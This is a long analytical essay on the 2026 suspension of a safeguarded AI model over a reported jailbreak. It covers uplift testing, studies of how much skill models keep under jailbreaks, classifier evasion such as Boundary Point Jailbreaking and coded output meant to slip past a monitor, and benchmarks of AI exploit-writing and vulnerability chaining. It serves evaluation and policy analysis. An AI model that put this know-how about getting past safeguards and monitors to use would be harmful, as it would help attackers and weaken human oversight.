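On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had by then received only verbal evidence from the government, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order.

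By 30 June Anthropic had run a larger comparison. It tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in the report, and whether they could produce the single exploit demonstration.

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Produced the same demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7; GPT-5.4 | Anthropic gives no result | Yes |

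Anthropic wrote that "many" less capable models could find the flaws and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. The second result covers more models, but writing a demonstration may well be easier than finding the flaw, especially if the prompt gives the flaw's location. Anthropic did not publish its prompts or say how often each model succeeded.

A match by GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the task was easy, because AISI counted the model's release in April among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. A match by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, is much better evidence that the task was easy. The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most for the uplift question, because it is an open-weight Chinese model that American export controls could not take away from anybody.

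Anthropic's result is believable, although the company had a great deal of money at stake and outsiders can't repeat its comparison without the report. The flaws were either in public catalogues or planted for the test, and by mid-2026 many models could find simple flaws in code they were given. After the controls ended, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs, but she described no tests of her own.

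Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has represented them accurately, their agreement is significant because Commerce had imposed the controls. But their reported view is about how hard the safeguards are to bypass, not whether weaker models could match what Amazon got.

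### The security experts' letter

Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and about 100 the next day. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter's central claim, that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". The signatories said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 had similar abilities. According to SC Media, they also argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not regard as an offensive capability.

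In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the ability that seemed to have alarmed the White House was producing proofs of concept, but only the Mythos models could turn those into fully autonomous attack chains. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

The signatories use these models for a living, so their letter is good evidence of what weaker models and existing tools can already do. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report when they signed, so the letter is weak evidence about the output Amazon obtained with this particular bypass.

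The letter's signatories also wrote that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". If so, Fable 5's output may have added nothing because the baseline was already dangerous. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker and opposed the controls, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. This supports Jassy's worry about all the leading models more than a worry about Fable 5 alone. A finding of "no uplift" implies that withdrawing one model won't help much, but the models that remain may still be dangerous.

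### Why officials were not persuaded

The government has published no technical assessment of the bypass, so we must rely mostly on officials' remarks. Officials said they feared that hostile actors could use a bypass to reach the model's hacking abilities. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) describes this as concern that these abilities would become available "to people who shouldn’t have them".

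David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei replied that the bypass was not serious and refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks also denied that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon had played any part.

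Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives two accounts of Anthropic's response. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking recalled the company's opening position as "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic said it had not refused to resolve the matter. Both could be describing the same conversation, in which Anthropic thought it was correcting an inflated severity rating and officials heard a company that would not act.

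Officials also worried about China, and the allegation became more alarming as other outlets repeated it. Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The next day Nolan summarised Semafor, Albergotti's outlet, as reporting that such a group was suspected of having already used the bypass Amazon discovered. The two allegations are very different, because a group with access to Mythos, which had far fewer cyber safeguards, would have had little need to bypass Fable 5's. The remedy for that access would be better vetting of customers, not a new classifier on Fable 5. Nobody has published evidence for either allegation, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

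The best argument for the controls came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. Anthropic had objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry if the government applied that standard to everyone. In effect, the official answered that the government would apply it only to models at Mythos's level.

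I think the real disagreement was over how to judge the bypass. Anthropic judged it by the output it had produced, and officials judged it by the model behind the safeguards. Bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards can't expose anything more dangerous than GPT-5.5, but a bypass of Fable 5's might expose Mythos 5 if somebody extended it. That possibility is a reasonable basis for urgent testing. But according to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass had already unlocked dangerous capabilities, and nothing in the public record supports that claim.

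### What a match with weaker models leaves open

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's output gave attackers little or no extra help. It is much weaker evidence about how much the bypass technique could help them, because the tasks were too easy to tell the models apart. A professional mathematician and a ten-year-old may both get full marks on a page of simple sums, despite the difference in their abilities.

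The uplift formula gives zero if every task in the test is already in B, however much capability the bypass exposes. Amazon's flaws all seem to have been in B, since weaker models could find them.

A better test would start from tasks that the unrestricted model can do and the baseline can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor has 100 tasks. The baseline models complete 70 of them between them, and Mythos 5 completes those 70 and another 20. Only the extra 20 can reveal whether a bypass of Fable 5 exposes anything special. The assessor would then run the bypass on those tasks and calculate

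share exposed = extra tasks completed under the bypass ÷ all extra tasks

If the bypassed model completes two of the 20, the share exposed is 10%, and if it completes 18, the share is 90%. Scoring the model on all 100 tasks would make this difference look much smaller, because a model that also completed the 70 easy tasks would score 72% in the first case and 88% in the second.

Anthropic has not published a test like this for Amazon's technique. Its statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is well supported for the flaws in the report. For harder flaws, the available evidence is Stamos's remark about Linux and Anthropic's general confidence in its safeguards. Researchers who looked hard for a universal bypass had not found one. That is somewhat reassuring, but a narrower technique could still work on a few difficult tasks.

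Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. So for the flaws in Amazon's report, the classifier may do little more than change which model finds them. It could still be worthwhile in case someone uses the same wording on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find.

That precaution makes defenders' work harder. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Moussouris had predicted this, and she points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they are left with the weaker model whenever a defensive request is blocked.

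### How an ordinary output comes to look dangerous

An assessment can overstate the danger even if every fact in it is true. The sentence "Researchers bypassed Fable 5 and used it to find vulnerabilities" is accurate, but most readers will imagine something much worse than what Moussouris describes.

"Found a vulnerability" usually suggests a new one, but when a flaw has been in a public catalogue for a year, a model may simply recognise it from its training data. Planted flaws avoid this problem, but the person who plants them also decides how hard they are to find. An assessor should ask which of the flaws nobody knew about beforehand. In Amazon's report, apparently none of the flaws in real software were previously unknown.

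Known flaws can still be useful to attackers because many people are slow to install updates. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the makers of the Firefox browser had published a security fix but not yet shipped it to users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The flaw is already public in such cases, so the uplift comes from producing a working exploit before users get the update. An assessor should therefore test whether the model can do that, rather than whether it can identify the flaw. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, this ability has been part of the baseline since at least October 2026.

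Work done by people also tends to be credited to the model. Moussouris wrote that the researchers turned the output into test scripts through a manual process. In CyberScoop's retelling, the researchers used that process to get Fable 5 to turn the output into automated scripts, which makes the model the author of the scripts. We can't tell from public sources who wrote what, and Anthropic does say that Fable 5 produced exploit code in one case. But if skilled researchers chose the code, reworded the request, picked out the useful parts of the answer and assembled the scripts, the result partly measures their skill. Evaluators can address this by logging every human step or by having the same people repeat the job with a weaker model. If they succeed again, their skill probably explains much of the original result.

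The comparison often comes too late. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the export controls, and Anthropic's eight-model comparison appeared 18 days after that. Amazon's researchers had apparently run Opus and Mythos alongside Fable 5, so they may already have had part of a baseline. If the government compared the outputs before it acted, it has not published the results. For a few simple flaws, running the same code through one downloadable model would probably have taken only hours, and it would have given both sides more concrete evidence to argue about.

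Finally, a powerful model's reputation affects how people judge everything it produces. Early reports described the researchers as having reached "the underlying Mythos model" or "portions" of it. This is literally true, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, but it is equally true of anyone who uses Fable 5 for any purpose. Anthropic had encouraged the association by publicly stressing for months how dangerous Mythos was, and then had to persuade officials that Haiku could have written this particular output. An assessor can reduce the effect by removing the models' names before experts grade the outputs. If the experts can't tell which output came from Fable 5, the model's name should not raise the rating.

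## Testing whether the model keeps its skill after a bypass

In June, officials judged how dangerous the bypass of Fable 5 was by the abilities of the model behind the safeguards. That makes sense only if the model hacks as well under a bypass as it does when no bypass is needed. Many bypasses hide the request in a long role-play or in a code that the model has to decipher, and the extra work can cause mistakes. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

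Developers often measure dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which an attacker normally can't get. If bypassing refusals makes the attacker's version less capable, the developer's test overstates what the attacker gets.

### Measuring the loss

An assessor gives the model the same tasks with and without the bypass and computes

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the bypass − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the bypass

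Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks when unrestricted, but only 45 under a bypass. Its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, so the tax is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. If a model that anyone can download solves 50 of the tasks, an attacker would probably do better with that model than with the bypass. Comparing the downloadable model with the unrestricted score of 60 would make the bypass look more useful than it is.

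A model's score without the bypass is hard to measure, because a safeguarded model refuses the tasks that matter. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this in *The Jailbreak Tax*, which introduced the term, by making models treat mathematics and biology questions with known answers as forbidden. For some models they used an instruction or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs, which set off the model's own refusals. They also reworded the problems to be about unicorns, to check that the odd subject matter wasn't causing the errors.

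Nikolić and colleagues then tried eight kinds of bypass, counting only the questions that the model answered, so that refusals would not count as lost accuracy. Under the worst bypass, one model lost 92% of its accuracy in mathematics, while a few bypasses caused almost no loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26%, even though some bypasses got it to answer more than 99% of the time. They found no clear link between how often a bypass worked and how much accuracy the model lost, so an attack success rate can't replace this test.

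They also found that larger models lost no less skill than smaller ones, and that performance fell no more on hard problems than on easy ones. A developer reading this in 2025 could reasonably have hoped that bypasses would continue to weaken more capable models.

### Twenty-eight bypasses on five Claude models

That hope is largely unfounded for newer models. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models. Most came from bug bounty hunters and expert teams who had attacked real safeguards, and the rest from published research. Nineteen disguise the request in some kind of code, and the other nine use methods such as role-play and planted instructions.

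The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. They asked each question in ten phrasings, both with and without the bypass, and kept the score from the best phrasing because a determined attacker would look for it. Averaged over all the bypasses and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%.

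The accuracies behind those averages, in percent, are:

| Question set | Haiku 4.5 without bypass | Haiku 4.5 with bypass | Share lost | Opus 4.6 without bypass | Opus 4.6 with bypass | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39% | 92.4 | 87.3 | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to bioweapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33% | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 32% | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6% |
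| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31% | 97.0 | 73.2 | 25% |

Most of Opus's average loss came from the cloning problems. On the other four sets, it lost only about 3.5% on average. Even under a bypass, it beat an unbypassed Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from the previous year, on all five sets. An attacker with a working bypass of Opus would therefore have had little reason to use Sonnet 4.5 instead.

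Weaker models seem to lose so much partly because they can't read the question. Zhu and colleagues found in transcripts that Opus 4.5 could decipher several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Bypasses that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. If that pattern holds for hacking, the Amazon researchers' simple change of wording probably reduced Fable 5's skill very little.

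Bypasses generally reduced accuracy most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each question set needs, the researchers measured how much the models improved when they could reason before answering. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only 1 on WMDP Bio, which is mostly recall. Across all the models, bypasses removed 21.8% of accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. They removed about 25% on the cloning problems, which ranked second in how much reasoning they need. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because there are only five question sets, which also differ in length and subject.

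Better models lost less skill after a bypass in 2026, whereas larger models had not in 2025. The models had improved enormously by 2026, but the choice of bypasses may also help explain the difference. Some of the bypasses that reduced skill most in the 2025 study had a second AI model rewrite the request, which can garble the question, and even a smarter model can't recover missing information. The 2026 bypasses follow fixed recipes that mostly keep the question intact, so a model that is good enough at deciphering can recover all of it.

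### How far to trust the averages

Most of the 28 bypasses would not get past the classifiers Anthropic now runs, so the averages mostly describe attacks that would fail. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests. Some elaborate codes got more than half of the requests past the classifiers but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of the requests through, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at its highest thinking setting. The 7.7% average loss is therefore too low for those codes and too high for Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Opus 4.6 at that setting.

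The automated attack produces many variants, and those that evaded the classifier best did not reduce the model's accuracy any more than the others did. This also undermines the idea that attackers must sacrifice more of the model's skill to get past better safeguards. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a developer's safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release, not rely on the jailbreak tax. Anthropic depends on safeguards to sell its strongest models, so it had little to gain from exaggerating this result.

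The study covers one company's models and no hacking tasks. Even if hacking required similar skills, the percentage losses might differ, because guesses score points on a multiple-choice test. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so pure guessing would score about 25%. Haiku 4.5 scored about 40 points above that level normally, but only 14 points above it under a bypass. It therefore lost roughly 64% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 39% of its total score. Hacking tasks rarely reward guesses this way, so a weak model's loss could look much larger on them.

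### A check that outsiders can run

People outside the big AI companies rarely have an unrestricted model to compare with. They can still test whether the wording of a bypass makes the model perform worse, by using that wording on harmless tasks that the model would do without it.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* because they were using a bypassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a stand-in for an unrestricted one. If the bypass had made Claude worse, their study would have underestimated how much capability its safeguards were blocking. They gave it 20 ordinary chemistry tasks twice, once with the bypass wording and once with a very similar prompt without it. Both prompts included the same detailed worked example, since a good example can improve answers by itself.

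An AI grader scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 8. Claude averaged 2.85 with the bypass wording and 2.75 without it, so there was no sign that the wording reduced its skill. The test covered one bypass on an old model, but the method takes little effort and would work just as well for hacking. An assessor could add the wording of a bypass reported for a newer model to ordinary programming jobs, such as repairing the dental clinic's booking site.

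The check can't detect a model that holds back only when a request is harmful. Such a model might repair the booking site perfectly, then give a vague or subtly broken answer when someone asks for a script to steal appointments. Zhu and colleagues' test has the same limitation because it uses harmless biology questions, and they acknowledge assuming that the losses carry over to harmful ones. The bomb sums from 2025 are closer to the real situation because the model was answering questions it had been inclined to refuse.

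### From exam questions to long hacking tasks

A multiple-choice question takes one or two turns, but breaking into a network can take hundreds of actions, so a small loss of accuracy per action can add up. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 67% of the time (0.98^20). If a bypass lowers the per-step rate to 95%, the model completes only about 36% of attacks, a relative drop of 46%. This calculation is pessimistic, since a capable model can notice a failed step and try again.

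Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on longer tasks. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals 30 open-ended biology research tasks, which it did using software tools and by delegating to other AI agents. Nine bypasses cut its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the exam questions. Losses on the research tasks ranged from under 2% to about 76%.

That 40% is an unreliable estimate of how much of the model's ability a skilled attacker would lose. For the five bypasses that use codes, the researchers told the agent to keep working in code throughout, so that a monitor could not simply read its output. The agent often went back to plain English, which a real monitor might have caught. The researchers had also adapted the bypasses from versions designed for single questions, and they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could preserve more of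 the model's ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in July, provides better evidence on hacking itself. OpenAI took the best universal bypass from its own automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, in which the model runs a command or uses another program. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the bypass and 83.0% with it, a tax of about 0.7% by the formula above.

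A bypass can leave a model's hacking skill almost intact, even over long tasks, but OpenAI measured this with blocking switched off. With the safeguards running, the model under the same bypass solved 10.0% of the tasks in early testing, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. An assessor needs results from both conditions, because the 83.0% measures the skill available if nothing blocks the attack, while the 10.0% measures what an attacker could actually get from the protected system at the time of early testing.

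AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards separately and, according to OpenAI, found universal bypasses for hacking in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. These bypasses also "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI gives no scores for AISI's bypasses, so the 83.0% should not be attributed to them.

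AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the conversation monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately what the classifiers had flagged. Without these advantages, criminals would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific bypasses AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Together with OpenAI's own measurement, this makes it unsafe to assume that a frontier model will be noticeably worse at hacking after a bypass.

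An average over a whole benchmark can still hide a loss of skill on the tasks the baseline models can't do. If those tasks need the most reasoning, a bypass might reduce performance on them by much more than 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't break the result down by difficulty, so an assessor interested in uplift should measure the loss on those tasks separately.

OpenAI has since made this kind of test part of how it judges bypasses, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Testers first establish that a bypass gets the model to do something that OpenAI's policies should block. They then measure how much skill the model has lost, using the exploit-development benchmark ExploitBench, and the result feeds into the severity rating. Four private testing firms found no bypass of Astra that met the criteria. OpenAI itself found new bypasses that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it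 added safeguards against them, but it gives no figure for how much of Astra's skill they preserved.

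## Testing whether the model can chain vulnerabilities

Bypassing a model's refusals exposes only the skills the model already has, even if the bypass doesn't weaken them. Many models can find software flaws but can't exploit them, and chaining several flaws to get past modern defences is harder still. An assessor who reads that a bypassed model could "hack" needs to know whether it found a flaw, exploited one, or chained several.

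### Four different abilities

Suppose the dental clinic's website uses a small program to resize the photos patients upload. Finding a flaw means noticing that the program never checks how large a photo is. Reproducing the flaw means making a photo that triggers it, which typically crashes the program. Writing an exploit means making a photo that gets the program to run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. But the program has few permissions on the clinic's server, so those commands may not be able to open the patient database. Chaining means combining this exploit with another flaw, perhaps in the server's operating system, to take over the whole machine.

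A model can often find a flaw just by reading the code. To exploit it, the model has to predict and control what the program does while it malfunctions. In a chain, each exploit must also leave the attacker with something the next one can use.

A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe sending Firefox's makers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all of them genuine. But when Opus 4.6 tried to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, it produced working exploits 181 times. However, even these exploits ran against a test program without the browser's sandbox, which limits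 what an attacker can reach after breaking into one part of the software.

Benchmarks show a similar gap between reproducing flaws and exploiting them. CyberMaterial reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, released to selected partners in June 2026, scored 85.6% at reproducing known flaws on CyberGym. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit. An earlier version was less than four points behind on CyberGym but more than 13 points behind on ExploitGym. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* puts Mythos 5 at 83.8% on CyberGym, close to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good at exploitation.

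Sometimes a model fails to produce an exploit because the flaw itself is hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that every earlier reviewer and automated tool had missed. The flaw lets an attacker overwrite only a few bytes of memory, and Carlini and colleagues think anyone would struggle to turn it into a working attack.

### How people mistake one ability for another

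For some flaws, being able to reproduce the flaw is almost the same as being able to exploit it. Anyone who reproduces the flaw in the clinic's appointment page has opened another patient's appointments, which is what the thief wanted. Reproducing the photo flaw, however, only crashes a program. The statement "the model reproduced a vulnerability" could describe either result.

News reports also attach numbers to the wrong ability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), from a Chinese news site, has a second headline in its page data that credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber with a 51% improvement in finding vulnerabilities. The 51% is actually the relative improvement on ExploitGym, where testers give the model the flaw. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes Axios as writing that the system had "identified" 1,724 flaws in Linux. This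 understates the result, because the system had reproduced all of them.

The word "chain" is confusing too, because security researchers also use it for the many small steps inside a single exploit. Mythos Preview wrote an attack on FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, that gave an outsider full control of the machine. The attack had many steps and was sent in several messages, but it relied on one vulnerability, so it is strong evidence that the model can exploit a vulnerability but no evidence that it can chain several.

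Nobody has published evidence that Fable 5 chained vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers, although Stamos thought the ability to chain them set the Mythos models apart.

### How tests separate the abilities

A tester can measure exploitation separately by telling the model what the flaw is and how to trigger it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) does this with 898 tasks based on known flaws in real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Academics designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and some help running experiments.

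The testing company Irregular gives the model much less to work with. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a set of tests on off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set route to success. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found an unknown flaw in a widely deployed database system and wrote an exploit that ran code with the database's privileges. This one success shows that the model can combine finding, reproducing and exploiting a flaw. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have missed the flaw or found it but failed to exploit it.

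It also matters whether the flaw is already public. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when the researchers asked it to exploit known Linux flaws. Testing on previously unknown flaws rules out this kind of recall. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memory probably explains some of that fall, but the new tasks may also have been harder.

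Modern systems have standard defences, such as shuffling the location of data in memory so that an attacker can't predict where it is. Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym with these defences off, then switched them on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. To succeed, a model must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission. An AI judge then checks whether the model used the assigned flaw. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 58 runs by hand, and one judge's verdicts matched their labels on all 58, while another's matched on 56.

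The number of tasks each model solved, out of 898, depends heavily on these choices:

| Model | Retrieved the secret, defences off | Did so through the assigned flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly as good as Mythos Preview in the first column and less than half as good in the last. The middle column best measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the first column is more relevant to what a bypass exposes, at least on a poorly defended system. For a well-defended system, the last column is much more realistic.

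The gap between the first two columns is also evidence about the models' ability to find flaws. In the 69 tasks that Mythos Preview solved by another route, it usually came across a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one. More rarely, a model rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched for a new one.

Some tests grade partial progress instead. Anthropic runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and rates the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and reached level 5 on ten targets. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at those levels, one at level 3 and none above that. If we counted every crash as a success, Mythos Preview would look a little more than twice as good as Opus 4.6, and we would miss that only Mythos Preview took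 complete control of any program.

ExploitGym doesn't measure chaining separately. It gives the model one flaw to start with, and although the model may use others along the way, the score doesn't show whether the exploit needed them.

### What the GPT-6 Cyber figures measure

The largest published exploit counts come from *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and exploited 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research setup. The model also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

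*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) describes the October run that produced the Linux figures, in which Linux's standard defences were on. AI agents selected 5,034 sections of code, about 7% of the kernel, and found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Over the next 30 hours, the system reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines. It then wrote 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user full control, called root access, and 291 demonstrations of information leaks. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws with a working exploit.

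| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,308 possible Linux flaws | Finding, before confirmation |
| 1,724 Linux flaws reproduced | Finding and reproducing |
| 948 Linux flaws exploited | Exploiting flaws that the system had itself found and reproduced |
| 48.5% on ExploitGym | Exploiting a known flaw that the tester supplies |
| 81 unknown Firefox flaws | Finding and reproducing |
| 40.3% on a new test with web applications | Finding flaws without seeing the source code |

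None of these figures measures chaining. Some of the 948 exploits may have combined several flaws, but the total doesn't separate them from exploits that used only one. The 291 information leaks may also matter more than they seem, since a leak that is nearly useless alone can complete a chain.

The system appears to have exploited 55% of the flaws it reproduced (948 of 1,724). The share could be higher, because the 1,724 may still include duplicates. Counting all 1,169 exploits instead of 948 gives 68%.

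The increase from 166 to 948 exploited flaws partly reflects higher spending. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the July run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $513,690, or about $3,100 per exploited flaw. The October run cost 2.4 times as much in total but only $1,279 per flaw. The newer system therefore exploited about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar, still a large improvement in three months. It also worked on a kernel that developers had been repairing between the two runs.

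OpenAI also had trouble with unassigned flaws. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks reached root through a flaw other than the assigned one, and the researchers then tightened the check. Without the tighter check, flaws that the system couldn't exploit would have counted as successes.

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so recall can't explain most of the result. Shao adds that the attacker first needs an ordinary account on the machine. This helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit 166 Linux flaws in the same month that OpenAI judged it unable to carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. Tests on whole networks also include the step of getting that first account.

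Comparing ExploitGym scores from different announcements would be a mistake. The 39.5% reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June is higher than the 32.1% OpenAI reported in November for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer model could be worse, but more likely the test conditions changed. Comparing 48.5% with 32.1% is safer because both figures come from the same announcement.

Also, these scores come from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gives only to approved defenders and trains to refuse less. Bypassing the refusals of GPT-6 Astra, the public model, would expose Astra's skills, which may be weaker. Astra scored 32.0% on the web application test, about eight percentage points below Cyber.

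### What Anthropic found about chains

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview contains much more direct evidence of chaining. Carlini and colleagues explain that a single flaw in Linux often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it. With all the defences on, neither is much use alone. An attacker who can write to memory but doesn't know where anything is stored may need a second flaw to find out.

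Mythos Preview can chain vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily tested software. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to gain root access to Linux. It also wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

Anthropic didn't say how many chains Mythos Preview attempted, so we can't tell how often it succeeds. The model found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. All its successes on Linux started from an account on the machine.

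Anthropic reports something closer to a success rate for known flaws. It gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. The model then tried to write an exploit for each, adding other flaws where necessary, and more than half of the attempts worked. One exploit that needed several flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000. But the rate combines single-flaw exploits with chains, and the two exploits Anthropic describes in detail require a permission that most well-defended machines don't grant.

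For some of the browser attacks, the model found the first flaws and combined them on its own, and the researchers then worked with it to make the result more serious. In one case, the result was a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. It isn't clear how much of this the model could have done alone.

Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims in April, because the flaws hadn't been fixed yet and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of the files, which it can later use to prove that it had the files at the time, but not that the exploits work.

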